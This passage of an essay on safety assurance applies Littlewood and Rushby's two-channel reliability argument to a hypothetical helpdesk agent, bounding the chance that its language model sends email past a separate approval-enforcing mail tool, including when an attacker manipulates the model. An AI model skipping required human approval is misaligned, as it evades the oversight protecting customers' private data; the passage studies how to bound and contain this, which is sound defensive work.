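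If both systems were known to fail once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to conclude that they fail together once in a million. Some situations are harder than others, so a demand that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple system is to be imperfect, meaning that it has any fault that could cause a critical failure.

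In the helpdesk agent, the language model corresponds to the complex system and the mail tool to the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that the language model tries to send a message without approval, and p_B the probability that the mail tool is imperfect. An unapproved message gets out only if the language model tries to send it and the mail tool lets it through. A perfect mail tool never does. At worst, an imperfect one lets through everything. Whether the tool has a fault does not depend on which email arrives next, so for known values of p_A and p_B

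P(unapproved message sent) ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose the language model tries to skip approval in 1% of runs, and the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the mail tool is imperfect. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.0002, or one in 5,000, on the probability that a run sends an unapproved message. The company would need about 15,000 clean runs to put a 95% upper limit at that level from clean runs alone. The bound averages over a 98% chance that no unapproved message ever gets out and a 2% chance that up to one run in 100 sends one.

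Test results can supply p_A, but they are not enough for p_B. Littlewood and Rushby list the evidence that could justify a low p_B: a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and an absence of failures in testing. The software must also be simple enough for such a claim to be plausible. The company can therefore use the method only if it decided early on to put approval in a small, separate mail tool. It could not make the same claim about the language model, however many clean runs it had. This is the best argument for the through-life view, because a design decision makes the test results much stronger evidence.

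The bound of one in 5,000 applies to ordinary email. An attacker may be able to make the language model attempt an unapproved send every time. That would raise p_A to 1 and the bound to 2%, which would depend only on the mail tool.

Reviewers also do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may have a common cause. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound that accounts for these linked doubts. Littlewood and Povyakalo address the same problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. In the helpdesk case, the common cause might again be a wrong requirement. If there is a 1% chance of that, and the reviewer assumes failure is certain in that case, the bound rises from 0.02% to about 1.02%.

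Littlewood and Rushby warn that detailed requirements for a component are often wrong, so they define failure by critical properties that come from the safety analysis of the whole system. The helpdesk company would start from the harm to a customer whose payment history reaches a stranger, and work back to what the mail tool must prevent. It would then probably notice that staff have to approve the exact text, which neither the proof nor the red team's scoring program would have revealed.
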